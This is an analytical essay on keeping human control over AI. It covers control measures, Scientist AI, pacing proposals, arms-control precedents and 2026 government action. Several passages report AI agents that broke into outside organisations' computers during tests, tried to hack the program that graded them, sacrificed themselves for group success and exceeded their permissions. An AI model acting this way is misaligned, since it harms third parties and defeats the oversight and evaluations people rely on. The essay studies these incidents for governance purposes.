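The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful ones. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without a decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite another survey, in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Such figures depend on what counts as use, and asking a chatbot to look for mistakes is very different from letting it treat the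 patient.

The AI Futures Project singles out AI companies, governments and armed forces, which matter more to human dominance than the average hospital does. AI companies are skilled at using their own systems and face little regulation when they do. If AI helped them build much better AI, the new AI could become very powerful while most of the economy was still learning to use older models. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on AI's power are external, such as laws, the need for real-world experiments and access to equipment, so a better design cannot remove them. They concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

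Slow adoption also gives little protection against deliberate harm. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the argument that AI is normal as it applies to jobs, but not as it applies to risk. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), agreeing that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They rely instead on resilience, which means strengthening whatever an attacker might target. For example, a hospital that fixes the weaknesses in its computers is safer from both human intruders and AI agents.

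### Directing AI and limiting it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as AI takes over more tasks, people will spend more of their working time specifying what it should do and supervising it. They compare this with the Industrial Revolution, after which most work was no longer physical labour. Predictions of mass replacement have failed before. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but Narayanan notes that official projections show the profession growing for decades.

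People could keep these supervisory jobs and still lose influence. The forum post *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* objects to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. A system that could make such decisions well would have to think roughly as broadly as a person. The executive could still set the company's goals and replace the system, but might no longer be able to judge its decisions, which is how gradual disempowerment could begin.

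Most research on keeping powerful AI safe concerns alignment, which means shaping a system's goals to match what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in ordinary means of control. An AI agent that buys supplies for a hospital can illustrate the ones they list:

- **Least privilege.** The agent can use the purchasing account but cannot open patient records.
- **Monitoring.** Software alerts a manager when the agent's orders look unusual.
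- **Circuit breakers.** All buying stops once the day's spending reaches a set amount.
- **Fail-safes.** If the agent breaks down, the hospital's standing orders continue.
- **Auditing.** Inspectors test the agent before the hospital uses it, and at intervals afterwards.
- **Formal verification.** Engineers prove mathematically that the payment program can never exceed its limit.

The hospital can use all of these without knowing the agent's goals. Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person either to approve actions without checking them or to slow the hospital so much that less careful rivals overtake it.

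The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, because they give people time to find something better, but it doubts they would hold a superintelligence. A good password keeps out an ordinary thief but not a foreign intelligence service with years to spend on one target. Intelligence services therefore care whether their officers are loyal, however good their computer security is. They also restrict what each officer can see, because they sometimes misjudge loyalty. The comparison supports using control and alignment together.

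Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by an AI system's own goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project compares this with early March 2020, when some people dismissed the possibility of a COVID-19 pandemic because it still depended on unproven assumptions. The comparison shows that an uncertain danger can deserve preparation, but it doesn't show that this one is likely.

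### Why agents might displace tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that people will not keep AI as a tool even if they could. His economic argument is that a system that acts for itself does not have to wait for a person, so a trading firm whose software only recommends trades will lose to one whose software makes them.

He also argues that agents become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from and what to think about. To find one faulty part among 1,024, a system that receives the test results for one part at a time, in a fixed order, needs about 512 results on average. A system that can choose its tests can check half the remaining parts at once and find the fault in ten tests. An AI system gains the same advantage when it can choose which experiment to run next or which line of reasoning to follow.

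Google's data centres followed the path Branwen describes. In 2016 an AI system recommended ways to save energy on cooling, and operators decided whether to follow them. In 2018 Google let the system adjust the cooling directly, but operators limited what it could do and could take back control at any time. The system became an agent with a narrow job, as in Drexler's scheme, and did not acquire goals beyond it. Choosing tests does not require such goals either, since a very simple program can search for a faulty part by repeatedly testing half of the parts that might contain the fault.

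Branwen's economic argument is stronger for decisions where errors cost little. Suppose a person earning $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check an AI system's decision, at a cost of $10. If the system errs 2% of the time and each error costs the company $100, errors cost an average of $2 per decision, so the company saves about $8 by skipping the check. If each error costs $10,000, the average is $200, and a $10 check that catches nine errors in ten prevents an average loss of $180.

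Competition therefore removes people first from decisions where mistakes cost the company little, even though those mistakes may cost someone else a lot. If the company pays only $100 of a $10,000 loss, it will still drop the human check. Making it liable for the full amount would reverse that choice, at least for harms it could pay for, but no company could compensate humanity for losing its dominance.

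People also influence which kind of AI gets built. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, argue that AI does not naturally develop towards replacing workers. They think too much research aims at full automation, and attribute this to economic incentives and the culture of computer science. They want more systems that help teams of people do better work. Such systems would have to earn their makers as much as agents do, or attract other support, to escape the pressure Branwen describes.

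### Who sets the goal, who checks and who can stop it

By 2026 the leading AI companies had delegated a large part of their own work to agents. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents had completed, unaided, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but Udinmwen (2026) emphasised in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they failed in 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models.

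A success rate of 46% leaves people a lot to do in longer projects. If a project consisted of five such tasks with independent chances of success, an agent would complete all five unaided only 2% of the time. At a success rate of 79%, it would do so 31% of the time. The need for people could therefore shrink quickly as success rates rise. When the rate doubled from 23% to 46%, the chance of completing all five tasks rose 32-fold.

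In an earlier report with the same main title, published in September, OpenAI wrote that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to pause a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take someone four to eight hours. An AI system classified the successes and failures, so OpenAI's measure of how much it depends on AI was partly based on an AI's judgment.

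The same report counted 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in mid-August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output. But OpenAI had measured running time, counting every eight hours as a day, so an agent that spends a day on a failed experiment adds a day to the total. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, an outside evaluation group, and concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

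AI can write most of a company's code while people still direct the work. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that month that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That figure does not show who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work, but the company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

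Code becomes harder to review as its volume grows. Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer who once contributed 100 lines a day would now contribute 4,500, which a colleague reading 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to read. Reviewers therefore have to rely on automatic tests, samples or other AI systems for much of the work.

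Consumers have also begun to delegate tasks to AI. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through any account its user connects, and can act without a new request, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta's competing agent had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada by October.

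| System | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research agents | Researchers, within priorities that people set | Researchers and monitoring software | Researchers and the company |
| Google DeepMind's coding agents | Engineers | Engineers, who steer or contribute to most changes | Engineers and the company |
| Claude at Anthropic | Staff, though Claude leads some of the work | Engineers, with limited time to read everything | The company |
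| OpenAI's Dots | The user, though the agent may decide when to act | The user, perhaps only after the email or purchase | The user, by disconnecting accounts, and OpenAI |

All four systems are agents by the definition used here, because they choose their own steps over a long task. They also work toward goals that people set. Branwen was therefore right that companies would move from tools to agents, and Drexler was right that an agent can do valuable work without broad goals of its own. People are losing control mainly where the amount of work has grown faster than the time they have to check it, as the third column of the table shows.

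In the summer of 2026, people at OpenAI could stop a particular AI system, but they immediately found other uses for the computers. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in August it imposed further restrictions on its Astra model. In the training OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra fell by 59.2% in a week. OpenAI moved most of that power to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%.

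### Rival readings of the 2026 intrusions

In 2026, several companies' AI systems broke into outside organisations' computers during tests. These intrusions prompted OpenAI's pause and gave both sides of the debate new evidence.

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes two explanations of these incidents. Many AI safety researchers saw them as a failure of alignment and expect worse ones as agents learn to hide their reasoning. Many security specialists saw them as the result of companies neglecting basic precautions. Both can be right, just as a manager can be at fault for leaving a safe open and an employee at fault for stealing from it.

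Kapoor and Narayanan side mainly with the security specialists. They think known methods of control would have prevented the most prominent intrusion, and that further spending on control will achieve more than the same on alignment. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also call for research on controlling more capable agents, tools that put existing research into practice, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools.

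Kapoor and Narayanan also revise their earlier position in the essay. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, and that control without alignment did not seem particularly hard. But the intrusions happened during testing, before release. They now say that they paid too little attention to this stage and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking. They still think control can keep pace with ability, but only with enough investment.

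These are substantial concessions, because the tool objection holds only if the controls work and people use them. The companies involved had more expertise and money than almost any other user of AI. If they left out precautions under competitive pressure, a small firm with a cheaper agent might do the same.

Kapoor and Narayanan also find support for their view that AI progress is continuous enough to give people warning. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they did, and the public reacted fiercely. This is reasonable evidence that early failures get discovered, especially when they affect outsiders who have their own reasons to investigate. But people know only about the intrusions they discover, and agents may get better at hiding them.

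In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, a student at Oxford, deny that the systems went rogue. They argue that the usual fear is contradictory because it assumes that a machine with general intelligence would carry out a command so literally that the result is absurd. A truly general intelligence, they argue, would question the command, as people do when a plan keeps running into trouble. They call language models "plot extenders", which continue a story from within and cannot recognise that it has stopped making sense. On this reading, the intrusions and the blackmail experiments show the limits of AI's generality.

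The description fits some of the evidence. Kutasov and colleagues also concluded that a model in an unfamiliar scene seemed to continue the story as a fictional AI would. But the contradiction disappears because understanding a command doesn't require caring about its purpose. An official can carry out a cruel order skillfully, knowing exactly what it will do. A machine with a fixed goal might likewise understand that people would object, and continue because respecting their objections was not part of its goal.

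Archer and Suhendra accept that such systems pose risks. A machine that cannot recognise when its task has become absurd can do damage without general intelligence, and is close to what Wiener warned about in 1960. Their reading matters more for future systems. If they are right, a system general enough to rival people could also question a bad command. It might then question good ones too, and people would have to persuade it instead of instructing it.

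Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, worries about how words such as "rogue" affect the law. Sinha argues that talk of escaping minds and talk of a coming utopia both distort people's understanding of computer systems and misdirect regulation. A legislator who pictures an escaped mind may overlook the company that ran the test. But blaming only the company could lead people to ignore what the system did with the freedom it had.

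Others see the intrusions as an early loss of control. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that the intrusion by OpenAI's agents removed its writer's doubts. The writer had followed the arguments for years and found them intellectually convincing, but had privately doubted that a serious loss of control was plausible within the next few years. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also described growing dangers in September and hoped that the industry would slow down.

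Whether the intrusions count as a loss of control depends on what people were supposed to control. The companies lost control of particular systems for a time, because the systems did things nobody had authorised. Afterwards people investigated, shut services down and changed the rules, so they could still correct the failure, and no other party displaced them. The incidents are therefore much better evidence that an agent can exceed its permission while working on a task people gave it than that AI systems have begun to pursue power for themselves. But they weaken the assumption that a system will stay within the task a person gives it.

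### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build very capable systems that are not agents. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues call their design Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world but have no goals to pursue in it. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

The design has two main parts. A world model produces theories that could explain the available data and gives each a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The system would treat what people write as something to explain, not as something to believe or imitate. If a company writes that its medicine is safe, the explanation may be that the medicine is safe, or that the company wants to sell it.

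Keeping several theories makes Scientist AI more cautious. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to a theory on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm, and a 10% probability to a theory on which the chance is 20%. A system that used only the most probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Combining both theories gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%. If people had set the limit at 1%, Scientist AI would advise against the action.

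Bengio and colleagues also want to leave out the ingredients of agency, so the system would have no lasting goals and could act only by answering questions. Its answers could still influence the world. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, the bank's customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for being right might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions. One safeguard is to ask it what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so that it gets no reward from the answer's effects.

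Scientist AI would face Branwen's objection if it were used in place of agents. It could work out which experiment would be most informative, but a person would have to decide to run it. In drug research, where experiments take weeks, waiting for that decision would add little delay. A trading firm or an army might find the wait unacceptable.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents, which is easier to reconcile with competition. The agent would suggest an action, Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. The extra work would depend largely on false alarms. If a company's agents took a million actions a day and the guardrail wrongly stopped 0.1% of them, reviewing those at 30 seconds each would take one person a little over eight hours. If it wrongly stopped 1%, the company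 would need about ten people.

The guardrail would also have to understand the agent's plans to foresee harm, so it would need to be nearly as able as the agent in the relevant areas. A guardrail without goals would have no reason to collude with the agent it checks, whereas a second agent used as a supervisor might. Developers would still have to show that training had produced a system without goals, and current methods for examining models are imperfect.

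Even a perfect Scientist AI would remain a tool only while people used it as one. Someone could write a short program that queries Scientist AI for the action most likely to make a company rich, takes that action, observes the result and repeats the process. The program and Scientist AI together would be an agent, although neither is one alone. Scientist AI's designers can leave out the last step in Karnofsky's account, but they cannot stop a user with free access to the system from adding it.

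## Proposals for keeping control and the record of restraint

A few lines of code can turn a tool into an agent, so people who want only tools would need rules about what others may build and run. Several other proposals also depend on such rules. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to prevent general AI. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, predicts human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would keep building AI, but more slowly. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore would have a citizens' assembly choose the speed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has suggested that people merge with machines. Richard Sutton, a founder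 of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), thinks people should prepare to hand over control to machines.

| Option | What must be true for it to work | Who backs it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build general AI | Governments can detect and stop every serious attempt, in every country | Aguirre, MIRI |
| Slow down | The leading developers slow down together and use the time to make AI safer | Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki |
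| Build only tools | Tools are nearly as useful as agents, or the law keeps agents out | Drexler, Bengio, Aguirre |
| Build systems that defer | Deference survives training, and survives growth in ability | Russell, Thornley |
| Build systems that share human values | Developers can choose the right values, instil them and check the result | Anthropic, in part |
| Strengthen institutions | Courts, parliaments and regulators keep their power over AI and act in time | Kulveit and colleagues, Landemore |
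| Merge with machines | The human part of the merged being still makes the decisions | Altman, in 2015 |
| Accept shared or lost dominance | AI systems treat people well by choice, or their success is worth the loss | Sutton |

Most backers of these proposals combine several of them. Bengio's Scientist AI, the theorems on deference and Anthropic's training on good values all concern how to build a safer system. None of them stops a company from choosing to build a dangerous one, so the dispute soon turns to politics.

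### Not building general AI

Aguirre would leave most AI legal. He defines general AI by its combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and he would ban systems that have all three at or above the level of the most capable people. A program that predicts protein shapes would stay legal because it is very intelligent but narrow, and so would a driverless car, which is autonomous but can only drive. Among the systems still allowed, riskier ones would get more oversight.

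He would enforce his proposal mainly by controlling computing power, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Developers would have to report how much computing they use, and governments would set hard caps of 10²⁷ operations for training a system and 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. The cap on running is meant to stop a system from working too fast for people to follow. Security features built into the chips could enforce both caps, much as a phone can lock itself after a theft.

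Aguirre also wants strict liability for systems that combine the three properties, so that a developer would pay for any harm its system did, even after taking every reasonable precaution. Developers of more limited systems would be exempt, which would give companies a financial reason to leave out autonomy or generality. But liability deters only harms a company could afford to pay for.

Aguirre's training cap already looks too high. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The cap would have allowed ten times that many. Regulators would have to keep lowering it as methods improved, and each reduction would affect a larger number of ordinary users of computing.

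The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is less demanding. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The statement does not explain how to enforce the ban, and it would allow general AI that only matches human ability. It therefore addresses the cautious version of the claim about dominance but not the bolder version, in which many human-level systems would be enough to end human dominance.

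MIRI doubts that AI would stay at the human level for long, partly because transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They propose that countries destroy a rogue data centre if diplomacy fails, a threat that could start a war. The threat is reasonable if extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence, as MIRI believes, but very hard to defend if the chance of extinction is one in a thousand.

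### Slowing down

Amodei wants companies to take longer over each advance, not to stop training models. Two developments persuaded him. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been improving much faster, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. OpenAI's agents had also broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet.

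He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute first called for one. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

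His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

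In an early trial, outside evaluators learned much more than they could pass on. Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR a high level of access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but a rival company or a foreign government would have to take those conclusions largely on trust.

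In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Companies also have to find a legal way to slow down together. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. They described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI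 and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued, alleging an illegal agreement.

The subscribers argue that rivals cheat their customers when they agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked for a narrow waiver for conversations about safety, while Altman replied that the work did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

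US law forbids agreements that restrain trade, not independent decisions, so the court may have to decide whether four public statements amount to an agreement. Good intentions might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court answered that only Congress could make such an exception. Whatever the outcome of this suit, companies that want to slow down together have a strong reason to want a law that requires it.

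### What a speed limit would measure

A limit needs a number that regulators can check. In November 2026 OpenAI's Pachocki suggested using pretraining loss, with companies agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict the next token in a text. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Developers average this over a large body of text that the model has not seen, and a lower average means better predictions. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39, and one that always gave it one half would have a loss of 0.69.

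Loss does track the recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, yet o3 scored 149 on an index of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that Anthropic therefore worries a cap would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

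A company could also cheat by making a capable model look weak. The loss becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to even one token that appears in the text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a very capable model that never produced the letter Z would therefore score terribly. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from honest changes in method.

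Larsen and colleagues worry more about advances that companies discover during a slowdown but do not use. Suppose AI would normally advance one step a month, a cap holds it still for a year, and companies then advance four steps a month until they catch up. They would return to the original path four months after the cap ended. People would have gained a year to prepare, but would then face four months of change at four times the normal speed. Larsen and colleagues still support the cap, preferably with limits on research into better training methods.

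Another approach is to limit the computing power a company uses to make AI more capable. When OpenAI restricted training on one model in August, most of the freed computing power went to other models, so such a limit would have to cover the whole company. Officials would then have to decide which work counts toward the limit. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) favors including some harmless work by mistake over leaving out work that speeds up AI. Counting everything would be simplest, but it would restrict the safety research the slowdown is meant to allow.

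### The case against stopping or slowing

The most common objection is that rivals will not stop. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, in *Keep the Future Human*, lists four ways a race can end: the racers stop because they agree to or are forced to, one wins and stops the others, they destroy each other's ability to continue, or they all reach superintelligence at about the same time. Aguirre expects the last outcome to end human control. He also accepts that no racer can safely stop alone.

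The strength of this objection depends on how dangerous each side thinks winning would be. Suppose a country values a world in which both sides slow down at 8. If it races while its rival slows down, it gets 10, or nothing if it loses control of its own AI. With a 10% chance of losing control, racing is worth 9, so the country will break the agreement. With a 30% chance, racing is worth 7, so it does better to keep the agreement. Yet it would still race if it expected its rival to. If an even race would be worth 5 without the danger, it is worth 3.5 with a 30% chance of losing control, which is still better than slowing down alone if that is worth only 2. An agreement therefore needs both sides to take the danger seriously and to be able to check that the other is complying.

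Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the United States could lose the race to superintelligence, provoke a war by racing, or win and then lose control of the superintelligence it built. They see little sign so far that China is determined to get there first, so an American rush might provoke China to race too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

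This conflicts with Anthropic's May 2026 argument that democracies must lead in AI and should keep their advantage in chips. Amodei wants both the lead and an agreement. The lead gives democracies something to bargain with, but China has little reason to sign an agreement that preserves that lead. The Toda Peace Institute objects that a coalition of democracies is too narrow to address a danger to everyone, and proposes a United Nations process with inspections modelled on arms control.

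Stopping AI could also concentrate power. A body able to inspect every large data centre and disable its chips would have power over everyone who depended on them. If a few licensed companies or armies kept advanced AI while nobody else could build it, humans would stay dominant over machines, but some humans would become much more powerful than the rest. Landemore's assembly is meant to represent humanity's diversity and to be independent of AI companies and national governments. It could find out what people want, but it would have no police, so governments would still have to carry out its decisions.

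Delay could also lead to deaths that general AI would have prevented. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that general AI would save five million lives a year, so that a year's delay would mean five million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. That is a small reduction to expect for anyone who thinks the danger is real and that researchers would use the year well. But this calculation counts only deaths, and people who lost their dominance might still live long, comfortable lives, so it is much less clear whether delay would be justified to prevent that loss.

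### Limiting access instead of intelligence

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) proposes letting AI become more intelligent but restricting what it knows and can do. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, describes a system's effect on the world as IKC + KC + C, where I is intelligence, K is useful knowledge and C is the actions open to the system, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

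A system with an I of 1, a K of 0.5 and a C of 0.2 has an effect of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence (I) reduces this to 0.35, while halving its access (C) reduces it to 0.2. Halving access always halves the effect, because C appears in every term of the formula. The formula expresses Luuk's view that a genius in a locked room can do little, so this result is not independent evidence for that view.

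In his model of research, an agent has a list of ideas, and a share r of them are productive. The agent picks the best idea with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so its chance of picking a productive idea is β + (1 − β)r. If one idea in ten is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 succeeds 91% of the time and one with a β of 0.1 succeeds 19% of the time, so the cleverer agent is 4.8 times as fast. Even if almost every idea were useless, it would be at most nine times as fast, because nine is the ratio of the two values of β.

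In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser needed 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long. Requiring official approval for some of the digital steps cut the cleverer agent's advantage from a factor of 8.6 to 2.8.

The ceiling holds only if intelligence does no more than help an agent choose from a given list of options. A cleverer agent might also think of better ideas, or find a quick test to replace a slow one. Luuk accepts that the protection is weakest in purely digital work, where tests take almost no time. The intrusions of 2026 were purely digital.

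### Nuclear weapons, germ weapons and cloning

Aguirre cites earlier limits on nuclear technology, weapons and human bioengineering as evidence that humanity can decide not to build something. Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging case. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, but there are nine today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections, and American protection gave allies such as West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

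The treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but the countries that already had them kept them, and the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. If AI followed the same pattern, only a few powers would have general AI. That would not protect human dominance if a single system escaping control were enough to end it.

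The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but includes no inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it, then secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992. Countries were most willing to give up weapons they did not much need. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because germs were unreliable weapons and it already had nuclear ones.

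No one is known to have cloned a human being, although scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and monkeys by 2018. Dozens of countries ban human cloning. A clone would bring its maker little profit, most people find the idea repellent, and most cloned animal embryos die. The related ban on editing the genes of babies held only until 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited some, for which he went to prison. His experiment affected three children, and the rest of the world had time to respond.

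| What helps restraint to last | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Human cloning | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce ingredients that others can see | Yes | No | No | Partly: chips and data centres, but not methods or copied models |
| Inspections | In most countries | No | No | Only first steps |
| Little to gain by breaking the rule | Only for protected allies | For most countries | Yes | No |
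| A clear line | Yes, a working bomb | No, since defensive research looks similar | Yes, a birth | No, since ability grows by degrees |
| The world can recover from one breach | So far | So far | Yes | Unknown |

AI most resembles nuclear weapons in needing equipment that few suppliers make or that is hard to hide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit limits on the development of the most advanced AI, which seems plausible for the biggest projects.

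AI differs from these earlier technologies in ways that make it harder to restrain. Enriched uranium has to be physically moved, but a thief could copy a trained model in hours, and better methods reduce the number of chips that the next developer needs. AI could also bring far greater profits than cloning and have more military uses than anthrax. The precedents therefore suggest that governments could slow the largest projects for some years, but they give much less reason to think that a ban could last for ever.

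### What governments did in 2026

The US government moved towards oversight of AI, though it rejected the term "oversight". A draft order would have given it 90 days to examine powerful new models before their release. Fortune (2026) reported that President Trump cancelled the signing, planned for 21 May, because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the order he signed in June cut the period to 30 days and made the arrangement voluntary.

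On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the department cited national security concerns without defining them. Anthropic had to withdraw the models and could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the government now licenses models in practice, although its own order disclaims any licensing requirement.

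The withdrawal shows that a state can still take a leading model out of use. But the government was worried about who could use the models, not whether people could control them. When companies reported failures of control later in the year, the government relied on companies' promises. At the White House on 29 September, six companies signed a one-page accord that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formal self-regulation, and Amodei, who signed it, called it only a start. The government also agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a small step towards the checking that any larger agreement would need.

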